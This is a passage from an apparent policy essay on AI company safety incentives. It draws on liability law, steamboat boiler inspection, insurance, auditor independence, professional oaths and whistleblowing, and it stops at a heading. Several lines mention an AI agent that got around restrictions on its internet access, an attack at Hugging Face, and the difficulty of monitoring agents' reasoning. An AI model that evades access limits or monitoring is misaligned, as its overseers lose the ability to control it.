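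This result is compatible with the race model because the two describe different dangers. Tsoy considers fairly minor errors and excludes catastrophes. In his model, businesses are harmed by their mistakes soon after making them, so they compete to make fewer. Companies get no such reward for preventing mistakes that hurt strangers or have never happened before. They may therefore become very good at preventing rude chatbot replies while still taking too many risks with rarer and much larger dangers.

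### How careful employees can make a careless company

Askell and colleagues argue that companies are made up of people who care about how their products affect others, and that assuming they don't care may encourage them to act that way. But a company can behave much worse than its employees would like.

One reason is that each employee decides alone, so Olson's account of large groups applies inside the company too. If 500 engineers would all prefer to delay a release, they could probably stop it by refusing together, but an engineer who refuses by herself may lose her job to someone more willing.

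A company's decisions also depend on who is willing to work there, and people who take the danger more seriously are less likely to be willing. Imagine 100 equally skilled researchers whose estimates of the chance of a disaster are spread evenly from 0 to 20 percent, averaging 10 percent. If everyone with an estimate above 10 percent turns down the job or resigns, the rest will have an average estimate of 5 percent. This can happen even if they are all honest and no manager planned it.

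Hiring for the right values could help, but it may also select people who already agree with the company. Weinberg reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told investors that the company looked for people "oriented toward the public benefit" and turned down very talented candidates who did not fit its culture. People hired this way may be more likely to object to something dangerous, but also more likely to believe that whatever Anthropic does is for the public benefit.

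Rapid growth makes a company's culture harder to preserve. Anthropic had 940 employees at the end of 2024 and about 5,300 in September 2026, so at least four in five had joined within the previous two years. Many employees at a company of that size presumably think about their work much as people do elsewhere, and worry more about their families and rent than about the end of the world.

Managers can also discourage objections, whether or not they intend to. In early October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. Korbak was the main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he wrote that OpenAI told him he was fired for how he communicated with METR, which was part of his job. He believed the real reason was his warnings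 that the company was losing its ability to monitor its agents' thinking.

OpenAI denied this. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said an investigation had found that the three researchers broke clear rules on handling sensitive information. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. The researchers disputed the allegations and warned of a "chilling" effect on their former colleagues, according to Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*.

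Outsiders cannot tell who is right, because OpenAI has not published its evidence. But the effect on other employees depends on what they believe happened. If an employee with $10 million in unvested shares thinks that speaking up carries a 5 percent chance of dismissal, she faces an expected loss of $500,000. She may well leave it to someone else, even if OpenAI's account is true.

### Evidence that staff take the danger seriously

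Some employees have put safety ahead of their own interests. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, resigned in September 2026 and warned that AI could kill everyone. According to NDTV, he left before his shares had vested, giving up money he could have had by staying quiet. When people like him resign, the company loses the employees who are most worried about the risks.

In July, employees of OpenAI and Anthropic jointly called on the United States to control the pace of AI development because they feared that it would outrun people's ability to regulate it. Continuing to work on AI while asking for a rule that binds everyone is sensible if stopping alone would achieve nothing. The appeal suggests that they knew about the danger and felt unable to reduce it by themselves, which fits an externality better than an honest belief that the work was safe.

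The companies have also slowed down at times. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused some training of its latest models for two weeks. It paused training again in September, after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access. Anthropic said in August that it had stopped outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some of its riskier training for several weeks.

These pauses cost money, and a company that did not care about safety might have avoided them. But they came after embarrassing incidents, when the companies also had commercial reasons to look careful and avoid another accident. A company can learn from a break-in at Hugging Face, but it may not get a similar warning before a much larger disaster.

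Altman also told Fortune that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it wanted to concentrate on safety. That delays a large payday for its staff, though they had been able to sell about $7 billion of shares the month before.

In the same month, Amodei published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that called on companies to improve their models more slowly. Altman agreed with the general idea, and their companies both promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. The reasoning of Askell and colleagues implies that a public offer like this can be useful even if neither company slows down at once, because it gives each a reason to trust the other a little more. Anthropic still went ahead with its share offering two months later and raised $81.3 billion (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO*).

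A decision Anthropic made earlier in the year is harder to reconcile with the essay. In February it dropped a promise to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor. This closely resembles the race model, in which a team's lead limits how careful it can be. Anthropic can reply that pausing alone would let less careful companies overtake it. But the new policy no longer requires a pause when rivals are close behind, which is when a promise to pause is most valuable.

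### The belief that a careful company should lead

The reply depends on a belief that seems to be common in AI companies. People who hold it think that somebody will build powerful AI whether or not it is safe, and that the world will be better off if the most careful company builds it first. A company that falls behind or goes bankrupt also loses its influence over laws and how the rest of the industry behaves.

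When a careful AI company joins a race against a careless one, the overall risk of disaster can fall or rise. Suppose a careless company working alone has a 10 percent chance of causing a disaster. A careful company with a 4 percent chance then joins the race, and each is equally likely to win. The overall chance of disaster falls to 7 percent. But if competition makes both companies hurry, and their chances rise to 16 and 8 percent, the overall chance is 12 percent. The careful company is still half as likely as its rival to cause a disaster, but the overall risk is higher than if it had never joined.

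Anthropic's founders left OpenAI in 2020 and built a company that emphasized safety more and may have pushed its rivals to do more. They also gave OpenAI one of its strongest competitors. Nobody knows which effect has mattered more. OpenAI foresaw the risk of competition in 2018, when it promised that if a careful project came close to building human-level AI first, it would stop competing with that project and help it.

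The belief is also suspiciously convenient for the people who hold it. People at every company can think that theirs is the careful one, but most of them must be wrong. If a small bonus could make applicants look safer to the Indian loan officers, $10 million in shares could easily lead an employee to believe, perhaps quite sincerely, that her company should stay ahead.

This belief would be easier to trust if the people who held it gained nothing from it. Anthropic's founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, but each founder's stake is worth more than $20 billion, so each would still keep more than $4 billion.

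## Liability, insurance and inspection

Whether a company is as careful as it thinks matters less if it has to pay for the harm it causes. Liability raises the company's share of the loss, *s*, towards 100 percent, which gives it a selfish reason to take any precaution that costs less than the harm it prevents. Lawmakers don't need to identify these precautions, because the company can do that itself.

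Under strict liability, a company pays for the harm it causes however careful it was, whereas under the negligence rule it pays only if it took less care than the law required. The new European directive treats defective software roughly according to strict liability. Under either rule, a company can pay only as much as it can afford.

### When the harm is bigger than the firm

Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how people and firms behave when they could cause more harm than they can pay for. Someone with $30,000 has no more to fear from a $100,000 court judgment than from a $30,000 one, since either would take everything. A firm with assets *A* that cares only about its expected gains and losses will therefore count the expected cost of an accident as

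*p* × (the smaller of *L* and *A*)

Suppose a $100 million precaution would cut the chance of a $100 billion harm from 1 percent to 0.5 percent. The expected saving to society is $500 million, five times the cost. But a firm with $5 billion in assets can lose no more than that, so it expects to save only $25 million and declines. It would need $20 billion in assets to break even on the precaution.

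Shavell found that the problem is less severe under the negligence rule, because a firm that takes enough care owes nothing. If courts expected firms to take this precaution, taking it would remove all of the firm's expected liability instead of half. A firm with $10 billion would then take the precaution, but the firm with $5 billion would still decline, since it would save only $50 million.

A firm may also take on projects that it should avoid altogether. If the project that creates this danger earns $300 million, it isn't worth doing, because the expected harm is $500 million even with the precaution. The firm will do it anyway, without the precaution, because its own expected loss is $50 million.

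The largest AI developers may be unable to pay for a $100 billion accident even if they are worth more than that, because a company's market value isn't cash and would probably collapse after such an accident. The harm could also be far larger. *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) notes that the coronavirus pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and that someone might use AI to release a worse virus. A company worth $1.5 trillion could pay for less than a tenth of a $16 trillion loss.

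Shavell considered several remedies. A law could bar firms with few assets, but some of them could easily afford the expected harm. In his example, a chemical plant could cause millions of dollars of damage, but so rarely that the expected loss was only about $100,000. Requiring $2 million in assets would exclude owners who would gladly pay $100,000 and run the plant well. Courts could instead pursue a firm's parent company or shareholders, which helps if they have money and some control over the firm. The threat of prison can deter people who have little money to lose. Regulators can also order a precaution directly, if they know what to order.

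### Exploding steamboats

American steamboats are a good historical test of liability and inspection because their boiler explosions killed people often enough for historians to measure the results. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate that explosions killed about 3,270 people between 1816 and 1848.

Ignorance was partly to blame for steamboat boiler explosions. Most happened at or near a dock. The pumps that fed water to the boilers ran off the boat's main shaft and stopped when the boat did, while the crew kept the fires burning to save time. The water level fell, and the exposed metal overheated and weakened. Crews knew that low water was dangerous but not why. One popular theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen, and that the hydrogen exploded. The engineer who let the water run low had reason to be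 careful, because he was on the boat too.

The owners had less to fear. They often hired engineers with as little as three months' training, and many owners were too poor to be worth suing when a passenger was injured. Several states tried to make owners more careful by passing inspection laws, starting with Alabama in 1826. But according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, these laws had almost no effect, because each applied only to travel within one state.

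In April 1838 the steamboat *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati, killing 151 people, and in July Congress passed the first federal safety regulation, the *Act to provide for the better security of the lives of passengers*. The act relied on both liability and inspection. If a boiler burst, the courts would presume that the owner or his crew had been negligent unless he proved otherwise. An employee whose negligence killed someone could face ten years' hard labour. Owners also had to have their boilers inspected every six months, and paid the inspector $5 each time.

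Few people sued, even though the liability provisions should have made it much easier for victims to win in court. Langlois and colleagues think one reason was that the typical owner couldn't have paid. The inspections were no better. The law prescribed no test, so an inspector only had to state that in his opinion the boiler was sound. The fees were his only income from the work, and an owner was unlikely to go back to an inspector who had failed his boat. Many inspections were careless or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector could tell very little just by looking at a boiler.

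In August 1852 the U.S. Congress set up a much stricter system for passenger steamboats. At least once a year, inspectors had to fill each boiler with water at one and a half times its permitted working pressure and see whether it held. They also checked that the pumps could supply enough water when the boat was standing still. Engineers and pilots now needed a licence.

The new law also changed how inspectors were paid. Langlois and colleagues write that the government took over the cost, but the act still charged owners between $20 and $35 a year. Owners paid the customs collector, and the Treasury paid inspectors a fixed salary, so an inspector earned the same whether he passed a boat or failed it. If he accepted any other payment, he lost his job and risked six months in prison. He also could not inspect a boat in which he or a business associate had an interest. Customs officers in most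 districts had to tell one another which boats had failed to get a licence, so an owner couldn't easily shop around for a more lenient inspector.

### What the two laws did to the death rate

Langlois and colleagues combined records of explosions on the Mississippi, the Ohio and other western rivers with estimates of how far passengers and crew travelled. Averaging their yearly figures gives these rates:

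| Years | Explosions per billion person-miles | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1825–1831 | 48 | 344 |
| 1832–1838 | 21 | 228 |
| 1839–1845 | 10 | 78 |
| 1846–1852 | 8 | 98 |
| 1853–1860 | 2 | 28 |

The rate of explosions had already fallen by more than half in the years before the 1838 law. The death rate fell by about two-thirds afterwards, but Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the law once they allowed for the earlier trend.

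They did find a clear effect of the 1852 law, which they estimate cut explosions by about 65 percent and deaths by about 83 percent from the levels otherwise expected. Easier lawsuits can't explain this, because the 1852 law dropped the presumption that an owner whose boiler burst had been negligent. The inspections, and especially the pressure test, are a more likely cause.

Other things changed around 1852. Steamboats were adopting a separate pump that kept working at the dock, and glass gauges that let the engineer see the water level. The Franklin Institute in Philadelphia had disproved the hydrogen theory in the 1830s, partly by blowing up boilers in a quarry, but it printed only 500 copies of its report. In 1849 the government issued 10,000 copies of a new report with long extracts from the Institute's. Langlois and colleagues suggest that this research may have saved more lives than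 the regulations did.

However, the timing of the drop suggests that the 1852 law contributed to it, since tests for a similar drop starting in 1848 or 1850 found nothing significant. The study also stresses that boats were already becoming safer. That is true of explosions, but the death rate was slightly higher in the seven years before the law than in the seven years before that.

The law may mainly have made boats safer sooner. In 1853 there were 77 percent fewer explosions per mile than expected from the earlier trend, but by 1860 the difference was only 42 percent. Explosions still caused 125 of the 474 steamboat deaths in 1860, according to *Scientific American*. Most of the others died in collisions, including 300 on one boat, the *Lady Elgin*.

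*Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, reports that seven boiler explosions killed more than 700 people in the eight months before the act passed. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply only about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, so this widely repeated total probably includes other waters or other kinds of accident.

### An insurer that inspected boilers

The 1852 law did not protect people who worked near boilers in factories and sawmills. In Britain, where factory boilers also killed many people, the government held inquiries but did not start regular inspections, as Bartrip (1980) recounts in *The State and the Steam-Boiler in Nineteenth-Century Britain*. A steamboat explosion could kill a hundred passengers in front of a crowd, but a factory explosion usually killed a few workers. According to HSB's company history, American factory owners assumed that boilers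 would explode and kill a worker or two.

HSB began in 1866 as the Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company. Its founders wanted insurance to give owners a reason to accept inspections and inspectors a reason to do them properly. If a Hartford inspector passed a bad boiler, his employer would have to pay for the damage, which was not the case for the steamboat inspectors of 1838.

The company's good early results are weak evidence that its inspections worked. Scientific American's *Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance* (1869) printed the company's own report that, of the 2,500 boilers in its care, one had suffered slight damage that month. Scientific American's *Steam Boilers Are Exploding Everywhere* (1881) published the company's records for the whole country in 1880, which list 170 explosions and 259 deaths. A proper test would need separate explosion rates for insured and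 uninsured boilers. Even then, insured boilers might have exploded less often because careful owners were more likely to buy insurance.

Hartford's standards for building boilers spread beyond its own customers when the American boiler manufacturers' association adopted them, according to Brennan's *The History of the National Board*. But many boilers were still dangerous. In the early twentieth century one exploded in a Massachusetts factory, killing 58 people and injuring 117. The state responded by setting up a board that published boiler rules in 1908. In 1915 the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published a national code that most states later wrote into law (ASME's *140 Years and Counting*). Some manufacturers objected to its limits on steam pressure, and ASME's *The True Harnessing of Steam* mentions that several railroad managers wanted different inspection rules.

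*Pressure vessel safety*, an article on the code's history, credits such codes with making boilers and similar equipment reliable. The codes very likely helped, since a written standard gives inspectors something definite to check. But it is hard to say how many lives they saved, because manufacturers had also replaced wrought iron with steel.

### When insurance makes people more careful

Insurance normally creates moral hazard, but Shavell showed that its effect on safety depends on whether the insurer can see how careful its customer is.

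Suppose the firm with $5 billion in assets must insure against the whole $100 billion harm. A fair premium would be $1 billion without the precaution and $500 million with it. If the insurer can check whether the firm has taken the precaution, the firm will spend $100 million on it to save $500 million. If the insurer can't check, the premium is the same either way, so the firm gains nothing from the precaution. Without insurance, the precaution would have reduced the firm's own expected loss by $25 million. Compulsory insurance can make a firm much safer or slightly more dangerous, depending on whether the insurer can check its precautions.

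In either case the firm will pay for more of the harm its project creates, which should discourage it from projects that aren't worth the risk. For the same reason, the law would have to force the firm to buy insurance, since about 95 percent of the premium would cover losses that it could never have paid and so had no selfish reason to insure. *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) confirmed that compulsory insurance tends to improve care only when insurers can observe how much care is taken. The Soviet Union banned liability insurance altogether, apparently because it feared that insured people would be careless.

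Insurers can encourage customers to be careful by charging safer customers less, leaving all customers with part of each loss, inspecting premises or refusing coverage. Some have paid for safety research and lobbied for stricter laws, since fewer accidents mean fewer claims. But *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) also describes insurers that charged too little to win customers, or encouraged customers to comply superficially and hide information that might be used in court.

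Trout argues that insurance reduces harm only if firms were taking too little care to begin with and the insurer improves their behaviour by more than the insurance worsens it. Firms may take too little care because, for instance, they lack the assets to pay damages, are overconfident or are racing their rivals. He expects the greatest benefit for catastrophes that hurt people who aren't the firm's customers, since a firm's fear of losing customers over a faulty product doesn't protect them.

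Trout thinks frontier AI meets the first condition, but that insurers won't meet the second by themselves. He recommends that governments require the few largest developers to insure against the catastrophes that ordinary policies exclude. Ideally, the developers would jointly own a single specialist insurer that covered them all. Without competitors, it would not need to cut prices to win business, and it would benefit from any safety research it paid for. A developer could not use an insurer it alone owned, because the risk would effectively stay with the company. He thinks a broad requirement covering routine risks would do less good.

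Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which would presumably benefit if governments required AI insurance, although he says it did not fund the research. Still, his plan is more demanding than one might expect from someone who only wanted to sell more policies.

Insuring AI developers may be harder than insuring boilers. Hartford could learn from 170 explosions a year. An insurer that covers five AI developers, each with a 1 percent chance of a catastrophe every year, would wait 20 years on average for its first claim. Until then it would have little evidence that its prices were right. It could also be judgment-proof itself. If it had $10 billion to pay claims and had promised to cover $100 billion, it would have only a tenth of the loss at stake, and could make the same mistakes as its customers.

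### Making AI companies pay for one another

Friedman, a law student at the University of Pennsylvania when he wrote his article, proposes that if a frontier AI developer causes a catastrophe and cannot pay everything it owes, the other frontier developers should have to cover the rest. American states already have a similar arrangement for insurance companies, in which the surviving companies help pay the claims of one that fails.

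Suppose five AI developers have $5 billion each, and one of them causes a $100 billion harm. Under the proposal, all five would lose everything. If that developer took the $100 million precaution, each of the five would expect to save $25 million, or $125 million in total. The developer still wouldn't pay for the whole precaution itself. But if all five contributed $20 million, each would come out $5 million ahead. They have a good chance of agreeing because Olson's argument about large groups applies less to a group of five.

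The companies would also have a reason to watch one another. Friedman thinks they could do this better than a regulator, since they know more about the technology and can act faster. They might agree on safety practices, pay for joint audits or share tools for detecting dangerous behaviour in AI models. At present a company that develops such a tool has little to gain by giving it to a competitor, but under the proposal it would have a reason to share the tool, because it could lose money if the competitor had an accident.

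Making competitors pay for a company's mistakes need not make the company less careful. Friedman's main argument is that they would pay only after the company had lost everything it had, so it would have as much to lose as before. This argument works, but he also considers making competitors pay sooner, because a bankrupt company's staff and technology might end up with somebody less scrupulous. If competitors started paying once the damage passed $2 billion, the company would expect to save only $10 million from the precaution instead of $25 million.

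He also points out that judgment-proof companies already create a similar moral hazard, except that the public pays. If the other developers paid instead, they could do much more about it than the public can. This is probably the strongest argument for the proposal, because five companies that each stand to lose billions are far more likely to act than millions of people who don't know they are at risk.

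His method of dividing the bill is less convincing. Safer companies are supposed to pay less, but he suggests estimating a company's risk from things like its computing power, the size of its models and its revenue from AI. These mainly measure how big the company is, so a company that doubled its spending on safety might owe no less than before.

A reckless company could also ruin a careful one that had no power to stop it. To prevent that, the careful company might demand to see its competitors' secrets, and competitors who meet to discuss safety might start to discuss prices. Friedman believes genuine cooperation on safety would probably be legal, but wants the law to say so explicitly. Developers in other countries might remain outside the scheme.

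Between them, the five companies in the example could pay only a quarter of the $100 billion, so they would still ignore most of the harm. As Friedman acknowledges, the proposal also depends on courts finding the first company liable. If victims can't show which AI system hurt them, or that anyone did anything wrong, no company will have to pay for harm caused by another.

### Outside inspectors at AI companies

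Courts, insurers and competitors can respond better to a company's behaviour if someone outside the company can see it. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to let in outside evaluators, who could help with this.

An evaluator who works inside a company will probably learn things that would never appear in a report, such as which tests worry the staff. She is also easier to influence than a visitor, because she needs the company's permission to be there and its employees' help to understand what she sees. Those employees may be reluctant to talk, especially at OpenAI. Tomek Korbak says he lost his job there over how he communicated with METR, though the company disputes his account.

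At the end of September, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord. It calls for the companies to have internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called it "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. A company could abandon it after falling behind its competitors, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

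Illinois has gone further by passing a law on AI audits. Unlike the accord, a law can bind companies that would rather not be audited. The steamboat law of 1838 was also binding, but it failed, partly because inspectors had no proper test to apply.

A boiler inspector can fill a boiler with water at more than its working pressure and see whether it bursts, but AI auditors have no comparable test to establish that a model won't cause a catastrophe. Testing a model may also be dangerous, as Hugging Face discovered. An auditor can more easily check whether a company has followed its own safety rules. That is useful, but certified compliance doesn't guarantee safety. Knight Capital's chief executive certified his firm's compliance with the rule on trading controls in the same year that a software error cost it $460 million.

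### Who pays the inspector

An auditor also needs to be able to give a bad report without suffering for it. The packagers of subprime mortgages paid the agencies that rated their securities, so an agency that was too strict could lose the work to a competitor. Concern for its reputation might keep an agency from deliberately inflating ratings, but even an honest agency can prefer the more generous of two reasonable assumptions, especially when a customer is waiting for the rating.

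AI auditors could be under even more pressure, because they would have so few potential customers. Suppose an auditor's income comes from six AI companies that each pay it $10 million a year. If it gives one of them a bad report and loses the contract, it loses a sixth of its income. If it gives a good report and is wrong, the catastrophe may be years away and will mostly hurt other people. The auditor therefore has much the same incentive to accept the risk as the company it checks.

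It is reasonable to make AI companies, rather than taxpayers, pay for inspections, since the companies create the risk. Steamboat owners paid for inspections under both the 1838 and 1852 laws, but under the 1852 law they could no longer reward an inspector for passing a boat or punish him for failing it. AI companies could likewise pay a fixed fee to a public body, which would choose the auditors, pay them and decide whether to keep them on. If the public body also told every auditor which companies had failed an inspection, a company that failed couldn't keep trying auditors until one passed it.

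Hartford solved the problem differently. It insured the boilers its inspectors checked, so it had to pay when one exploded. An insurer that inspected the AI companies it covered would have a similar reason to be strict. But this works only for losses the insurer could survive, so for the largest risks, inspectors whose pay doesn't depend on the result of the inspection would still be safer.

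## Professional duties and the freedom to object

Even a strict inspector usually knows less about a product than the engineers who built it. Those engineers can refuse to do unsafe work or warn somebody outside the company, but they may lose their jobs for doing either. Some professions try to make the consequences of doing unsafe work worse for their members than the consequences of refusing.

### What a licence can do

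An American engineer normally needs a degree, about four years' experience and passes in two exams to get a licence. In return, the law reserves certain work for licence holders, such as approving the plans for a bridge. They have a duty to put public safety ahead of their employer's wishes, and a state board can take away the licence of an engineer who approves a dangerous design.

The professional in the earlier example gains $10,000 from a shortcut that carries a 1 percent chance of a $5 million loss, of which she bears 2 percent, so her expected loss is $1,000. If she also has a licence worth $1 million in future earnings, and the board would revoke it after a disaster, her expected loss rises to $11,000, just enough to stop her. If the board would revoke it for the shortcut itself, and has a 5 percent chance of finding out, she expects to lose another $50,000 even if nothing goes wrong.

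Unlike a clawback, punishing the shortcut also deters a professional who wrongly thinks the shortcut is safe, as long as she expects the board to find out.

The effect of an engineer's refusal also depends on how many colleagues would refuse. An employer who needs a licensed engineer's approval can't turn to someone without a license. The employer would have to ask ten licensed engineers on average before one agreed if nine in ten would refuse, but only two if half would.

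Licensing keeps capable people out of the profession and lets those who have a licence charge more. A board made up largely of engineers may also be lenient with other engineers. Most American states exempt engineers who work for manufacturers, so many of the people who design cars and rockets never need a licence.

### The exam with 81 candidates

In 1998, Texas became the first state to license software engineers, according to the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE, 2018). NSPE and three other bodies later developed a national exam, which candidates first took in 2013. NCEES, the council that runs American engineering exams, dropped it after April 2019, by which time 81 candidates had taken it in five sittings. By comparison, 615 people took the chemical engineering exam for the first time in the period covered by NSPE's *Most Popular PE Exams Pass Rates* (2025).

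IEEE-USA InSight, a magazine for American electrical and computer engineers, blamed the low numbers partly on a general engineering exam that candidates had to pass first, which covered material many competent software engineers had never studied. Engineers also had little reason to get a licence, because hardly any software job requires one. The threat of losing a voluntary licence would do little to deter an engineer who can work just as well without it.

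Professional societies for computing have codes of ethics and can expel members who break them, but an expelled AI developer can go on training models. A government could require AI developers to hold a licence, but it would then have to decide what to put in the licensing exam, which is hard without an agreed test of a model's safety. It could more easily impose a duty to the public without requiring an exam, and punish people who hide test results or ignore their company's own safety rules.

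### Bankers and coin tosses

A duty might influence people even if nobody enforces it, because they come to see careful work as part of the job. A profession's unwritten rules could also encourage bad behaviour. In 2014 Alain Cohn, Ernst Fehr and Michel André Maréchal of the University of Zurich looked for this effect among bankers.

Researchers asked 128 employees of a large international bank to toss a coin ten times in private and report the results online. Each winning toss could earn about $20, as long as the person reported at least as many wins as a randomly chosen participant in an earlier trial. Nobody could check an individual's tosses, but an honest group should win about half of them. Before they started, some employees answered questions about their work and the others about their leisure time.

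The bankers who had answered questions about leisure reported winning 51.6 percent of their coin tosses, which could easily be luck. Those who had answered questions about work reported winning 58.2 percent, according to Discover's *Bankers' Bad Behavior Is Driven by Workplace Culture*. If their luck was average, they lied about roughly one in six losing tosses. The researchers found no such effect in 133 people from other industries. Thinking about banking also didn't make students less honest, so the thought of money doesn't seem to explain the result.

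Rahwan, Yoeli and Fasolo (2019) repeated the experiment with 620 bankers in the Asia Pacific region and 148 in the Middle East, and found no significant effect (*Heterogeneity in banker culture and its influence on dishonesty*). Asia Pacific bankers who had answered questions about work claimed about 0.1 more wins in ten tosses than those who had not, compared with about 0.7 in the original study. Both Asia Pacific groups claimed slightly more wins than a fair coin should produce, so some of these bankers were probably lying whether or not they had been asked about work.

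The questions about work may not have had the intended effect in the Middle East. To check, the researchers gave people word puzzles and counted the answers connected with banking. When asked to complete a word ending in "ock", 47 of the 71 bankers who had just answered questions about work wrote "clock" and only two wrote "stock". But they worked for a commercial bank, where they may rarely think about shares.

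A bigger problem is which banks took part. The researchers approached 27 financial institutions, including 14 investment banks, and only two commercial banks agreed, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Bankers Are Better Than Their Reputation* (2019). The original 2014 study had received a lot of publicity, and a bank that suspected its staff of cheating would have been very unlikely to volunteer. Ritter (2019) reported in *Maybe banking culture doesn't always make people dishonest* that the bank in the original study had been involved in several prominent legal disputes.

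Both results could be right if the problem lies in particular firms and not in banking as a whole. The original study gives some reason to doubt this, because it also tested 80 people from other banks and found no significant difference between them and the main group, though that is a small sample. The evidence so far doesn't show that banking makes people dishonest, but the norms at some banks might.

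Rahwan and her colleagues also told some of the Asia Pacific bankers that their winnings would go to charity. These bankers claimed about as many wins as those who could keep the money. People may therefore bend the rules for a good cause as readily as for themselves, and this could include staff at AI companies who pledge their shares to charity.

### The Dutch bankers' oath

The Netherlands tried to improve bankers' norms by law. Board members of financial institutions have had to take an oath of integrity since 2013, and all bank employees since 2015. They promise, among other things, to make the customer's interests central. Loonen and Rutgers, in *Swearing to be a good banker*, point out that the government had no empirical study suggesting the oath would work. According to DutchNews' *Bankers must uphold oath of integrity, says finance minister* (2016), researchers found that two thirds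 of the staff who swore the oath did not feel bound by it.

Weitzel and Kirchler (2021), in *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice*, sent people posing as customers to 201 branches of two Dutch banks. Each customer wanted an €8,000 car, had €12,000 in savings and asked whether to take out a loan. A Dutch budgeting institute recommends that someone in this position keep €3,800 in reserve. That leaves €8,200, enough to buy the car, but the bank would earn more from the loan.

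Of the advisers, 46.3 percent favoured the loan, but only 29.9 percent did when the customer first asked what the bankers' oath was for. Asking how the bank protected its customers' interests, without mentioning the oath, had no such effect.

This tested the effect of reminding advisers of the oath, since all of them had already sworn it. Some may also have worried that a customer who knew about the oath would file a complaint. The risk was small, since the disciplinary body made at most 24 rulings a year between 2016 and 2019, among about 87,000 employees, though advisers may not have known that.

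The advisers also had little to gain from the loan. Dutch law had banned commissions on such products, although Weitzel and Kirchler (2022) note in a later version of *The Banker's Oath And Financial Advice* that selling loans could still help an adviser meet targets and win promotion. Even so, nearly a third of those reminded of the oath recommended the loan. An oath would probably have less effect on someone with $10 million in shares.

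An experiment in *Are mandatory oaths effective in groups?* (Kingsuwankul, 2025) gives another reason for doubt. A compulsory oath reduced lying when group members were paid independently, but had only a marginal effect when their pay was linked, as it is when everyone in a company holds shares. Voluntary oaths worked better in both cases.

If AI companies want to use an oath, the Dutch results suggest they shouldn't rely on a ceremony in an employee's first week. They could instead ask everyone at the meeting where a release is approved what they owe the public. This takes a few minutes and is worth trying even if the effect is much smaller than it was in Dutch banks.

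### Who exposes fraud

Employees are well placed to expose wrongdoing at their company because they come across the evidence in their ordinary work, whereas outsiders have to search for it. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) identified who first exposed each of 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004. Employees exposed 17 percent, auditors 10 percent and the Securities and Exchange Commission only 7 percent.

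Professionals who use their freedom to object often suffer for it. In 45 percent of the fraud cases that employees exposed, the whistleblower stayed anonymous. Of the employees who were publicly named, 82 percent said they had been fired, had resigned under pressure or had seen their duties change significantly. Auditors who exposed a fraud were more likely to lose the client than those who did not.

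Money affects whether employees report fraud. Under the False Claims Act, someone who reports a fraud against the American government can receive 15 to 30 percent of what the government recovers. Such cases are most common in health care, because the government pays many of the bills. Employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, compared with 14 percent in other industries, and the gap remained after adjustment for other differences between industries.

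In the cases Dyck and colleagues studied, successful whistleblowers under this law collected an average of $46.7 million. With an award that size, an employee who expects to lose $2 million in future earnings would come out ahead on average with even a 5 percent chance of success. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection against retaliation Congress introduced in 2002 led more employees to come forward, but this result is much less certain because they had only about two years of data after the change.

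Rewards might also tempt people to make things up, but an earlier version, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2007), found that the rewards did not increase frivolous lawsuits. A later American programme that rewards people who report financial misconduct seems to have discouraged fraud as well as exposing it. Chicago Booth's *Do Whistleblowing Laws Work?* reports Philip Berger and Heemin Lee's estimate that the programme made fraud 12 to 22 percent less likely.

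These rewards would be hard to copy for AI safety because the government pays them out of money it recovers from the company. If an engineer's warning prevents a disaster, there is no money to recover.

### What happened to Roger Boisjoly

Roger Boisjoly was one of the Thiokol engineers who opposed the Challenger launch. McDonough (2021) recounts in *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle* that six months earlier, Boisjoly had sent a vice president a memo warning that the O-ring problem could lead to "a catastrophe of the highest order". The memo is evidence against Vaughan's view that almost none of the engineers expected a catastrophe, although Boisjoly may not have expected one on that particular flight.

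After the accident, he told the Presidential Commission what had happened. His colleagues and managers shunned him, and the company took him off space projects. He became depressed, took medical leave for post-traumatic stress disorder and then resigned. He later said that the astronaut Sally Ride, who hugged him, was the only person who offered him support after his testimony. The Independent's *Engineer's seven years of misery for telling truth* reports that he could not work for five years and needed seven to recover.

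Boisjoly filed two suits against Thiokol for a total of $3 billion, according to Deseret News' *Federal judge dismisses Boisjoly's lawsuits against Thiokol*. One used the procedure that has made some health care whistleblowers rich. The judge, Winder (1988), dismissed both in *Boisjoly v. Morton Thiokol, Inc*. Boisjoly claimed that the company had threatened his job, tried to discredit him and removed him from the accident investigation. Winder wrote that such conduct was "certainly not desirable", but not outrageous enough for Boisjoly to recover damages for emotional distress.

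Boisjoly eventually built a new career as a consultant and expert witness, gave more than 300 lectures and won several awards. Even NASA sent him a certificate of appreciation. But an engineer deciding whether to speak up is more likely to think about the first seven years. He advised potential whistleblowers to think carefully because they would pay "a very high price".

Boisjoly's story also shows that a professional duty has limits when the people around an engineer do not share it. He did what a code of ethics would have required, and his colleagues treated him as a traitor.

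### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

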